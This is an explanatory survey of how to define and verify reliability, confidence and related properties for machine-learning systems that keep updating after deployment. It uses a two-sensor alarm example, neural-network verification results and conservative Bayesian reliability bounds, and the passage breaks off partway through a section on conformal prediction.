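# Formal definitions of explainability, confidence, transparency, reliability and vulnerability for machine-learning systems that keep learning

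## What is an adaptive learning system, and what does it mean to verify one?

An adaptive learner is a machine-learning system that keeps changing after it goes into use. In ordinary machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until a formula fits a collection of examples. The parameters then stay fixed while people use the system. In an adaptive learner, a procedure keeps changing the system in response to new data, so the version in use in June may differ from the one its makers tested in March. Many spam filters and fraud detectors work this way, and language-model agents that keep notes for themselves are a newer example.

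Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement, rather than testing it on examples. It was developed around programs that stay the same, and systems that change pose two difficulties. First, a proof covers only one program, so it no longer applies once the system has changed into a different one. Second, it is unclear what to prove. People want learning systems to be explainable, reliable, transparent, justified in their confidence and hard to attack, but each of these terms has several candidate definitions, from fields as different as software reliability, statistics, logic, auditing and computer security.

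### Versions, updates and drift

Write θₜ for everything inside the system at step t that affects its output: parameters, stored memory, structure. As long as θₜ does not change, the system is an ordinary function from inputs to outputs, and that fixed function is a *version*. Then a batch of data Dₜ arrives, and an *update rule* U produces the next version:

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Dₜ)

The world outside is a probability distribution Pₜ over pairs of inputs and correct outputs. It has a subscript because it may change too.

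*Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum by van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), similarly describes a learner as a function that takes in data and returns a new program. The memorandum also points out that this makes verification harder. A classical algorithm has the same properties whatever its input, but a learner gets some of its properties from its data, and nobody has the future data when writing the proof.

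*Drift* is change over time in Pₜ. The mix of inputs may change, as may the relation between an input and its correct output. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a powered mobility aid for a child with a disability, where the right amount of help changes as the child's skills develop. The paper notes that such drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Drift and model updates can each occur without the other.

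Several quite different arrangements fit the equation above.

| Arrangement | When the update rule runs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Every few days or months, on accumulated data | All parameters, often from scratch |
| Online learning | After each example or small batch | Parameters, by a small step |
| Continual learning | When a new task or kind of data arrives | Parameters, with the aim of keeping earlier skills |
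| Test-time adaptation | While the system is answering, on the unlabelled inputs themselves | Usually a small share of the parameters |
| Language-model agent | During fine-tuning, or whenever the agent writes to its memory | Parameters in fine-tuning, stored text in memory |

For verification, the important difference is how long each version lasts. Scheduled retraining leaves days or weeks to examine a version, while under test-time adaptation a version may exist for only a single batch of inputs. The memory-writing agent poses a different problem because its parameters may never change. An inspector who compared only parameter files would conclude that the system had not changed, so θₜ has to include the memory.

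### A two-sensor alarm

The running example is an alarm with two sensors, whose readings x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. The alarm sounds when a weighted sum of the readings is high enough.

- Version A sounds when 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0.
- Version B, which replaces it after an update, sounds when 1.2x₁ + 1.8x₂ − 1.5 ≥ 0.

The owners require the alarm to sound whenever x₁ ≥ 0.8. Version A satisfies this rule. Both its weights are positive, so its lowest score under the rule is at (0.8, 0), where it is 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.1, just high enough to sound the alarm. Version B's score at the same point is 0.96 − 1.5 = −0.54, so the alarm stays silent, as it does even at (1, 0), where the first sensor is at its maximum.

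Version A can turn into version B without any carelessness. Suppose the alarm learns by the perceptron rule, one of the oldest update rules in machine learning. For each example that the current version gets wrong, the rule adds a multiple of the input to the weights if the alarm should have sounded, and subtracts it if the alarm should have stayed quiet. It also adds the multiple itself to the constant term in the first case and subtracts it in the second. Suppose the multiple is 2, and version A makes two mistakes on the new batch, missing a real incident at (0.3, 0.7) and raising a false alarm at (0.7, 0.3). The first weight then changes by 2 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.8, the second changes by +0.8, and the two changes to the constant cancel, which gives exactly version B.

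Version B gets both of those examples right, so a test on the new data shows an improvement from zero correct to two. Neither example has x₁ ≥ 0.8, so the rule applies to neither, yet the update broke the rule. Whether random testing reveals the fault depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they are spread evenly over the square, version B fails on about 23% of the inputs the rule covers, and a tester would soon notice. If the two sensors nearly always rise together, the failing inputs are rare and a long test could miss them.

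This rule involves only readings and the alarm, so it holds regardless of drift as long as version A stays in place. But a requirement such as "miss fewer than one real incident in a hundred" depends on Pₜ, so drift can break it even if no parameter changes.

### The five words

In plain terms, the five property words stand for these questions:

- *Reliability*: how often does the system do the right thing under the conditions in which people actually use it?
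- *Confidence*: when the system attaches a probability to an answer, does that number match how often such answers turn out right?
- *Explainability*: can someone give a reason for an output that a person can follow and that really accounts for the output?
- *Transparency*: can an outside observer find out how an output came about, and from which version?
- *Vulnerability*: how much damage can an attacker do who controls some of the inputs or some of the training data?

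Jeannette Wing's review article *Trustworthy AI* (2021) lists similar one-line questions for reliability, security, transparency and explainability, along with other properties such as fairness and privacy. The list has no entry for confidence; the closest is accuracy on unseen data. Wing also warns that some properties, including transparency, may be impossible to formalize. A formal definition of one of these words may therefore capture only part of what people mean by it, and a proof would then cover only that part.

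### Specification and proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets out the usual form of a verification problem. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ. It outputs yes if S satisfies Φ in E and no if it doesn't. It typically supplies a counterexample with a no, and some tools supply a proof with a yes. For the alarm, S is one version, E is the statement that readings lie between 0 and 1, and Φ is the owners' rule. The verifier outputs yes for version A and no for version B, with (0.8, 0) as the counterexample.

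The property Φ is the specification. Many specifications follow a pattern that *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes as assumption and guarantee. For example, *assuming* that x₁ is at least 0.8, the system *guarantees* an alarm. For machine learning, Wing proposes stating the assumptions about data explicitly, as D, M ⊨ P, which means that given data of kind D, the model M satisfies the property P. This matters most for properties such as reliability, which make no sense until we specify what data the system will receive.

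A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and *complete* if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. In practice, most tools can also return "unknown", giving up some completeness to stay sound.

A verifier cannot try every input in a region, since there are infinitely many. For a linear formula like the alarm's it is enough to examine the worst corner. Neural networks bend, however. A common building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes its input through when positive and outputs zero otherwise. Take a network with two such units,

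f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1,

and the specification f(x) ≥ 0. There are two main ways to prove it.

**Constraint solving** searches for a counterexample, an x between 0 and 1 with f(x) < 0. Each unit is either on or off, and the network is linear for each combination, so a solver can check each one exactly. Here the first unit always outputs x. f(x) is therefore x when the second unit is off and x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 when it is on. Neither is negative on this range, so the specification holds. The method can be slow for large networks because n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

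**Bound propagation** passes the whole interval through the network at once. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 1. That bound is correct but wider than the real range of 0 to 0.5, because the calculation ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. Since the bound includes negative values, the verifier has to return "unknown". It can then split the interval in two. For x up to 0.5 the bounds become 0 and 0.5, and for x above 0.5 they become 0 and 1. Neither half goes below zero, which completes the proof. Splitting repeatedly in this way is called branch and bound.

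The plain interval method needs only one pass through the network, but its bounds get looser with depth. *SafeAdapt* (2026), a paper on updating decision-making systems safely, notes that tighter methods such as CROWN can replace it but require more computation. CROWN tracks how each output depends on the inputs, while the interval method keeps only a lowest and a highest value.

An annual competition tests how well these methods work on larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track, on networks of up to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that propagates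 bounds but does no cutting, produced 544 proofs. The difference in proofs shows roughly how much cutting and other refinements add.

One long-standing set of problems in the competition, ACAS Xu, closely resembles the alarm. It is a family of 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The specifications cover whole regions of flight situations. When researchers first checked them, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

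The tools' speed has improved more clearly than their trustworthiness. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. The worst total, 955, came largely from a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Another entry, SobolBox, declares a property proved when a search over sampled inputs finds no violation, and its own description calls those results "high-confidence but unsound". A sound method can have an unsound implementation, and some entries do not aim for soundness at all.

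Each of these problems concerns networks that have stopped changing. In the doctoral project abstract *Formal Verification of Continuous-Learning Cyber-Physical Systems*, Flinkow observes that most verification approaches assume the model stops learning once it is in use.

### Properties of a version, of a history and of an update

A *version property* is a property that a single fixed version has or lacks. "If x₁ ≥ 0.8, sound the alarm" is a version property, and so are all the ACAS Xu specifications.

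Some requirements make sense only for a whole sequence of versions θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, …. Van Wesel and Goodloe use the example of an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift. "Do not shift down in first gear" is a version property, but "The rate of convergence should be bounded" concerns the entire course of learning and can't be checked by inspecting one version. The same is true of a limit on how many incidents an alarm that updates every night may miss in a year.

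An *update property* either relates a version to its successor or holds for any data the update rule receives. For the alarm, one might require that every input that triggers it before an update still triggers it afterward. The update from A to B violates this requirement at (0.8, 0), where losing the alarm is a fault, and at (0.7, 0.3), where the update was meant to correct a false alarm. Enforcing the requirement would therefore have blocked the improvement along with the fault. Choosing an update property means deciding which changes are desirable, which is harder than prohibiting all of them.

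The other form of update property requires that, for every possible batch D, the version U(θ, D) obeys the owners' rule. The perceptron alarm fails this requirement, and the batch of two corrections is the counterexample. A counterexample to this kind of property is a dataset, rather than an input as it is for a version property.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, give a general definition along these lines. Let M be a mechanism that looks at the current parameters θ and a new dataset D′ and proposes a change to add to θ. Let φ be a score for bad behaviour on an example, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The mechanism is δ-safe if

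for every D′, E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where E is the average over the examples (x, y) of the original task. In words: whatever the new data, average bad behaviour on the old task stays at or below δ. The paper points out some consequences. Since D′ may be empty, the current version must already meet the limit. The definition promises nothing about performance on the new task, because an adversary might have chosen D′. And a mechanism that never changes anything satisfies it trivially, so the definition is useful only alongside some measure of how much the system can still learn.

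"For every D′" does not conflict with Wing's remark that nobody wants to prove a property for all data distributions, because the two concern different data. Wing is referring to the inputs on which a model has to perform well, and most conceivable distributions of those inputs don't occur in the world. In Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' definition, D′ is the data that drive the update, which may come from strangers.

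An update property can support a proof that a system will keep meeting its specification indefinitely. Van Wesel and Goodloe state that if the specification held when learning began and every change is valid, it still holds after any number of changes. This is a proof by induction, so it needs a first version that meets the specification and an update rule that turns *any* version meeting the specification into another that does. Showing this for the current version alone covers only the next update. Limiting the size of each change is not enough, because small changes can add up. If every update may lower version A's margin of 0.1 by up to 0.01, eleven updates can break the rule.

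Until recently, the field's standard language for verification problems, VNN-LIB, could not state a property relating two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 1.0 assumed a single network. People got round this by merging two networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. In version 2.0, a problem can declare several networks and state that one is equal or isomorphic to another. A standard tool can now take "wherever A sounds, B sounds" as a property to check. A claim about every version that U could ever produce does not fit the format as directly, because each problem still refers to particular network files.

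### The demand for definitions

The call for formal definitions goes back to 2016, when Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their paper for a workshop on safety and control. Two of its five challenges bear directly on adaptive learners. One is to specify precisely what a component should do, for example one that tells humans from other objects in a street scene. The other is that the system keeps learning, so verification must either account for its future changes or proceed step by step as it changes.

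One partial answer to the specification problem is to specify the behavior of the whole system instead of the learning component. For example, a specification can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object without defining a pedestrian. This works well for collisions but helps less with confidence or explainability, which concern the learning component's own output.

A year later, van Wesel and Goodloe took a stricter position on learning. They wrote that static verification makes little sense for a system that learns in use, because learning invalidates the result, so verification has to happen while the system runs. This is too strong as a general conclusion, because a proved update property covers versions that do not exist yet, and their own induction argument relies on such a property. It is a fair description of version properties, which have to be established again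 for each new version unless someone can show that the old proof still applies.

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of US workshops, recommended that engineers replace "design, verify, and deploy" with "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design". Abeywickrama and colleagues found that industrial standards follow the older sequence and assume engineers can define requirements completely before a system goes into operation. They asked for certification that continues at run time and for ways to revise the specifications themselves, but deliberately put off the question of how to formalise them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes certification from a single pre-deployment snapshot as poorly suited to systems whose models and surroundings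 both change.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observe that completely re-evaluating a system after each update is often impractical because it costs too much, takes too long, or needs training data that is no longer accessible. This is a practical reason to want definitions precise enough for a machine to check whether a system meets them, ideally with one check covering many updates.

The *Verified Trustworthy Software Systems Problem Book 2024* (Dongol and Raad, 2024), a list of open problems from VeTSS, the UK's research institute for verified software, puts specification first among its themes. This theme includes formal models of AI that state safety and security guarantees, and specifications of what an AI model guarantees about its classifications and predictions. It also covers how to know that a specification is correct and how to ensure that an adversary has not altered it. Keeping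 proofs valid when software changes is a separate theme, and an adaptive learner falls under both. Tampering is also a more serious problem for such a system than for ordinary software. A specification like "at least 95% accuracy on the reference set" depends on data, and if the reference set grows along with the training data, anyone who can add to it can change what the specification requires without editing its text.

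## How can reliability be defined and measured when the system keeps changing?

Software engineers treat reliability as a probability. *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2022) defines it as the probability that software works without failure for a given number of uses or length of time. This probability depends on the user as well as the software, because a fault causes failures only for people whose inputs trigger it. Engineers describe how a system is used with an *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives.

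For a fixed model, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

λ = Σₓ 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] · P(x)

Here f(x) is the model's output, y(x) is the correct output, and P(x) is the share of uses in which the input is x. The bracket is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. This λ equals the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If the uses are independent, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ.

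In an adaptive learner every term can move:

λₜ = Σₓ 1[fₜ(x) ≠ yₜ(x)] · Pₜ(x)

An update changes f, and drift changes P, y or both. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds a third thing that can change, the procedure that decides what counts as a failure. If a language model grades the answers and someone replaces it, the measured failure rate can jump even though the service stays the same.

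Suppose that for the two-sensor alarm, a demand is any reading with x₁ ≥ 0.8, and a failure is when the alarm stays silent. Version A then has λ = 0 under every profile, and version B has λ ≈ 0.23 under an even spread. At a site where the two sensors rise together, except that the second is dead and reads zero in one demand out of a thousand, version B has λ = 0.001. If the second sensor starts to be dead in one demand out of a hundred, λ rises to 0.01 without any update to the system.

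The number of faults an update repairs is a poor guide to its effect on the failure rate λ. Zhao recounts a 1984 study by Adams of nine IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that appears every five years prevents 0.2. An update that fixes a hundred of the rare faults but adds one that appears every five years therefore makes the system less reliable.

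### Three measures for a sequence of versions

Suppose version t handles nₜ uses, out of N in total. There are at least three ways to turn the separate rates into a requirement:

- *Version reliability*: λₜ stays below a limit for every t.
- *Average failure rate*: Σ nₜλₜ / N stays below a limit.
- *Mission reliability*: the probability of no failure in all N uses, which is the product of the terms (1 − λₜ)^nₜ if failures are independent and the rates do not depend on earlier failures.

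The table compares three histories, each with ten versions that last 500 uses.

| History | Worst version | Average rate | Chance of no failure in 5,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version fails 1 time in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.67% |
| Nine versions never fail, one fails 1 time in 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.66% |
| Every version fails 1 time in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 95% |

The average and the mission figure each differ little between the top two rows, because at low failure rates both depend almost entirely on the expected total number of failures. But a person who relied on the system only during the bad version's 500 uses faced ten times the average risk. Mission reliability is also very demanding, since a 95% chance of no failures over 5,000 uses requires a failure rate near 1 in 100,000.

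Mission reliability has a further defect for systems that learn from their mistakes. The perceptron alarm updates only after a wrong output. If any wrong output counts as a failure, the alarm never updates during a mission without failures, so the probability of such a mission depends only on version A. Mission reliability therefore does not measure how well later versions perform.

A limit on every version is the safest of the three choices for an adaptive learner. It implies the same limit on the average, whereas the average can meet a limit that some versions violate. However, it is hard to get enough evidence about each version.

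### How much evidence one version can supply

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give the classical calculation for a system that has not failed yet. If the true failure rate is p, the system survives n independent uses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim a rate of at most p with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough uses to bring that probability down to 0.05. For p = 1 in 1,000,

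n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

One failure in a thousand uses is a realistic target. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives it as the requirement for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. If the system fails once during the test, the number of uses needed to show that it meets this target rises to about 4,740.

The 95% describes the strength of the evidence. A system that fails more often than once in 1,000 uses would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 uses without a failure. To distinguish this confidence from the failure rate, Zhao uses an invented example of a customer-support service that must have serious failures in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Tests put the rate at 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the service, even though it may well be good enough.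 Confidence in a claim about the failure rate is also separate from a model's confidence in a single answer, which the next section covers.

If the model is replaced every 500 uses, a clean record for one version only supports a 95% upper bound of about 6 failures in 1,000, since solving (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.006. Ten clean versions make 5,000 failure-free uses, which give a 95% upper bound of about 6 failures in 10,000 on the average rate across versions. This bound holds even if the versions have different failure rates, because for any given average, a clean record is most likely when all the rates are equal. But the same record is compatible with nine perfect versions followed by a tenth, now in use, that fails 6 times in 1,000.

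The owners could test each new version on 2,995 fresh cases before releasing it. The cases would have to have known correct answers, come from the current operational profile and be independent of one another. Zhao warns that 2,000 linked observations, such as turns in the same conversations, can contain far less information than 2,000 separate ones. Testing on this scale is not feasible for a system that updates with every batch.

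The alternative is to count evidence about the old version toward the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) explains that IEC 61508 forbids this, because the standard counts past use only for an identical system under identical conditions. The researchers consider this rule too strict, since small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do. The old record is still relevant, and the problem is to determine how much it should count.

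### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference can combine test results with earlier knowledge. An assessor starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and each failure-free use shifts probability toward lower rates. Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible rate, so the prior is the weak point. A prior chosen for its convenient formula may imply beliefs that the assessor doesn't hold.

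Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to make only a few statements that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then finds the prior that gives the worst result out of all those that fit the statements. If the assessor wants the expected failure rate, the worst prior for this example puts 90% of its weight at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at a single higher rate. That rate is high enough to noticeably raise the expected failure rate, but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed its tests.

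Caution about prior assumptions requires many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many demands a system must handle without a failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will also handle the next 46. A uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, requires 4,602. They then keep only three facts about that prior: the probability it gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those facts requires 46,861 demands, about 42,000 more, because the assessor no longer assumes the prior's exact shape.

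After a failure, engineers often repair the fault and restart the count. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one failure then raises the total from 4,602 demands to 9,229. In a system that learns from its errors, each failure triggers a repair, so restarting the count after every update would remove every failure from the record.

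### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to a system that replaces an older one. The assessor combines what the evidence supports about the old system's failure rate with a probability that the new system's rate is no higher. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most 1 time in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 11%, so the probability that the new system also fails at most 1 time in 1,000 is at least 89%.

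The stated beliefs leave the remaining 11% of probability unconstrained. Before any tests, the worst case is that all of it falls on the new system always failing, which makes the expected failure rate 0.11. Ten failure-free tests lower this worst-case rate to 0.005, and a thousand lower it to 0.00104. It never goes below 0.001, however many tests follow, because the stated beliefs allow the new system's failure rate to be exactly at the old system's limit.

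The same beliefs help with the version that lasts 500 uses. If it has a clean record, the worst-case confidence that its failure rate is at most p, for p of 0.001 or more, is

0.89 · 0.999⁵⁰⁰ / (0.89 · 0.999⁵⁰⁰ + 0.11 · (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰).

This reaches 95% at p ≈ 0.0027, so the carried-over evidence has improved the bound from 6 in 1,000 to 2.7 in 1,000. But at p = 0.001 the expression equals 0.89 for any number of tests, because the worst prior puts the remaining 11% of probability just above the limit, where tests can hardly detect it.

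The improvement depends on c, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no real case in which anyone has quantified it. Salako and colleagues suggest basing c on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. For adaptive learners, better results on new data are a poor basis for setting c. Version B of the alarm did better than version A on the new batch, which might persuade an owner to set c at 95%, even though the update broke the rule.

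A better basis is a relation between the inputs on which the two versions fail. Salako and colleagues consider a system with an added safety monitor that can catch failures but not cause them. The new system fails only where the old one did, so its failure rate is no higher under any operational profile. For the alarm, the corresponding update property is "wherever x₁ ≥ 0.8 and A sounds, B sounds". This property would still let an update correct the false alarm at (0.7, 0.3), whereas a ban on losing any alarm would not. A proof of the property would justify a c close to 1.

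Several things can go wrong even when c is well founded.

**Doubts accumulate over updates.** Littlewood and colleagues analyse a single replacement. If each of nine successive updates has a 10% chance of making the system worse, the guaranteed probability that it still meets the original limit falls from 99% to 9%, and a tenth update reduces it to zero. To keep the total doubt at 5% over a hundred updates, each update would need a 99.96% probability of being no worse than the version before it. Testing every version would recover some of the loss, but the argument suits occasional retraining much better than continuous learning.

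**The operational profile can change.** Even if the new version provably fails only on inputs where the old one did, those inputs may now occur more often. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics covers one system that moves to a new environment, assuming the new environment is no more stressful. As a warning, they cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused Ariane 4's inertial platform on a similar assumption that proved false. An adaptive learner under drift needs both assumptions: that the new version fails only where the old one did, and that the new environment is no more stressful.

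Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old version's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new version can be too optimistic, even when the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old version's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new version, reusing the old distribution gives an expected rate of 0.9 in 100,000, while the worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The tests rule out a very bad new version but cannot show that it is better than a very good old one.

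**More evidence from the old situation can weaken a reliability claim about the new one.** Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that moves from one city to another. As fatality-free miles in the first city accumulate, the car needs fewer miles in the second to support the same claim, sometimes none. Beyond a certain point, the number of miles needed in the second city rises again without limit. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a car that is superb in the first city but falls just short of adequate in the second, and a huge record in the first city makes that possibility dominate. Salako and colleagues treat such absurd results as a reason to check whether the assessor has left out a belief that the evidence would justify.

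The floor at the old system's limit disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old system never fails. If that confidence is 50% and the other beliefs are unchanged, 10,000 failure-free tests reduce the worst-case expected failure rate to 0.000037. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that anyone could have such confidence in a learned model for a real application, because failures are too easy to find. They are right if every misclassification counts as a failure, but a formal proof can justify the confidence for a narrower kind of failure. For example, version A provably never stays silent when x₁ ≥ 0.8.

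### Estimating the failure rate region by region

All the calculations so far treat the model as a black box that either fails or doesn't. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) look at how a neural network behaves in small regions of its input space and combine the results according to the operational profile. Their running example, like the alarm, has two inputs between 0 and 1. The closest two data points with different correct labels are about 0.004 apart, so they divide the input square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of that length and assume that all inputs within a cell have the same correct label.

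For each cell i they estimate two numbers. Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in the cell, which they get by smoothing the data points into a density. λᵢ is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong, which they get by sampling inputs at random within the cell. Low λᵢ is a form of local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't upset the answer. Robustness alone would not be enough, since a network that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust, so they count only robustness to the correct label. The overall failure rate is

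λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ · λᵢ

and the uncertainties in the estimates combine into an upper bound at a chosen confidence level.

Zhao and colleagues designed the method for pretrained models, but the formula suits a changing system because it separates changes in the inputs from changes in the model. After the inputs drift, an assessor can re-estimate the Opᵢ and keep the λᵢ. After a model update, the assessor can keep the Opᵢ and re-estimate the λᵢ by sampling the cells again, without waiting for new uses.

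The method's main weakness is how it handles cells that contain no data. Zhao and colleagues label such a cell by a vote of the network's own predictions, assuming that the network does better than chance in every cell. Suppose the alarm's data include no readings with a high x₁ and an x₂ near zero. Version B stays silent throughout that corner, so the vote would label silence as correct and the estimate would show no failures there, even though this is exactly where the update broke the rule. The method also assumes that the dataset follows the operational profile, although developers often balance training data across categories. Finally, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 250 intervals would make nearly a trillion cells.

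*CUBICS* (2026) uses much coarser regions. It divides operation into situations, defined in its test scenario by rain, wind and time of day, and updates a separate success rate for each while the system runs. The scenario simulates 5,000 cycles of a perception component whose true failure rate in each situation is known. Separate rates make it possible to adjust for a rainier season, but a model update would still make the past counts in every situation doubtful.

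### Attaching a claim to a version

Standards and theory have mostly avoided the problem of updates. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, covers only learning that finishes before the system goes into service. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that traditional learning theory assumes a single unchanging data distribution and no longer holds when that distribution changes.

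Zhao proposes that every reliability claim be valid for only a limited time. Each claim would apply to specified users, failures, and versions of the service and grading procedure. It would also have a review date and a list of changes that require an earlier reassessment. For a language-model service, the version includes the system prompt, retrieval, filters and routing as well as the model's weights. Light monitoring would continue between full assessments. Nobody has yet validated this research agenda as a whole. Zhao leaves full AI agents for later work, partly because their tools and memory can change independently of the model.

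Such claims need detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. It finds that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The log it recommends also stores the software version with each decision. An adaptive learner's history can't be divided into the right blocks of 500 uses without that information.

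Other recent work deals with the decision to update. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) defines reliability as a pair of scores for each time window: how well the model ranks cases and how accurate its stated probabilities are. After each window, a policy determines whether the model is left alone, recalibrated, retrained on the last three years of data, or both recalibrated and retrained. The scores require known outcomes and any change takes effect in the next window, so after an update the latest scores describe a version that is no longer in use. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an ageing model makes. Under the arithmetic of failure-free uses, retraining has another drawback, because it discards much of the evidence about the model it replaces.

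If a version must be deployed before the evidence is complete, its owners can limit how much depends on it. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, which Bishop and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars. The operator starts with a small deployment and calculates a conservative probability of no failure over a short future period. Safe operation raises that probability, which justifies a larger deployment. For an adaptive learner, the natural period is the time until the next update. With a uniform prior, 500 failure-free uses give only about a 50% chance that the next 500 will also be failure-free, assuming the version stays the same.

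## What does a stated confidence mean when the data and the model both move?

Many models attach a probability to each answer. Suppose the two-sensor alarm now displays the probability of a real incident, and it shows 80% for one reading. One outcome cannot prove that number wrong, because an 80% chance allows for both outcomes. The owners can check it only over many readings.

### Calibration and coverage

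A model is *calibrated* if, among the cases where it states a probability p, the event happens in a share p of them:

P(Y = 1 | p̂(X) = p) = p, for every p the model states.

Here p̂(X) is the displayed probability, and Y is 1 if there is a real incident. A calibrated model may still be uninformative. If one reading in ten comes from an incident, an alarm that always displays 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling incidents from normal readings.

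When a model outputs a set of answers C(X), its *coverage* is P(Y ∈ C(X)), the probability that the set contains the correct answer Y. The target is usually written 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate. The alarm's set can be {incident}, {quiet}, both or neither, and with α = 0.1 it should contain the correct answer nine times in ten.

Both definitions use a probability P that the owners must estimate from past cases. Those cases are a fair guide to the next one if all the cases are *exchangeable*, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. Van Wesel and Goodloe call the stronger assumption that data are drawn this way "always invalid to some degree", because the data a system receives in use rarely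 follow the distribution of its training data.

Drift can ruin calibration even when the model stays the same. Suppose a certain reading is four times as likely during an incident as in quiet conditions, and half of all past readings came from incidents. The correct probability of an incident given that reading is then 80%. If incidents later account for only one reading in ten, the odds become 4 to 9 and the correct probability falls to 31%, but the alarm still displays 80%.

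When a model is updated from version A to version B, version B may display 80% for a different group of readings than version A did, so version A's good record at 80% is not evidence about version B.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into sets with guaranteed coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the common "split" version, which works like this for the alarm:

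1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model did not learn from, say 99.
2. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability the model gives that answer.
3. Calculate the score of the correct answer in each of the 99 cases, and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new reading, include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

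An answer is therefore included in the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. The set is {incident} when the alarm displays 80%, and it contains both answers when the alarm displays 60%.

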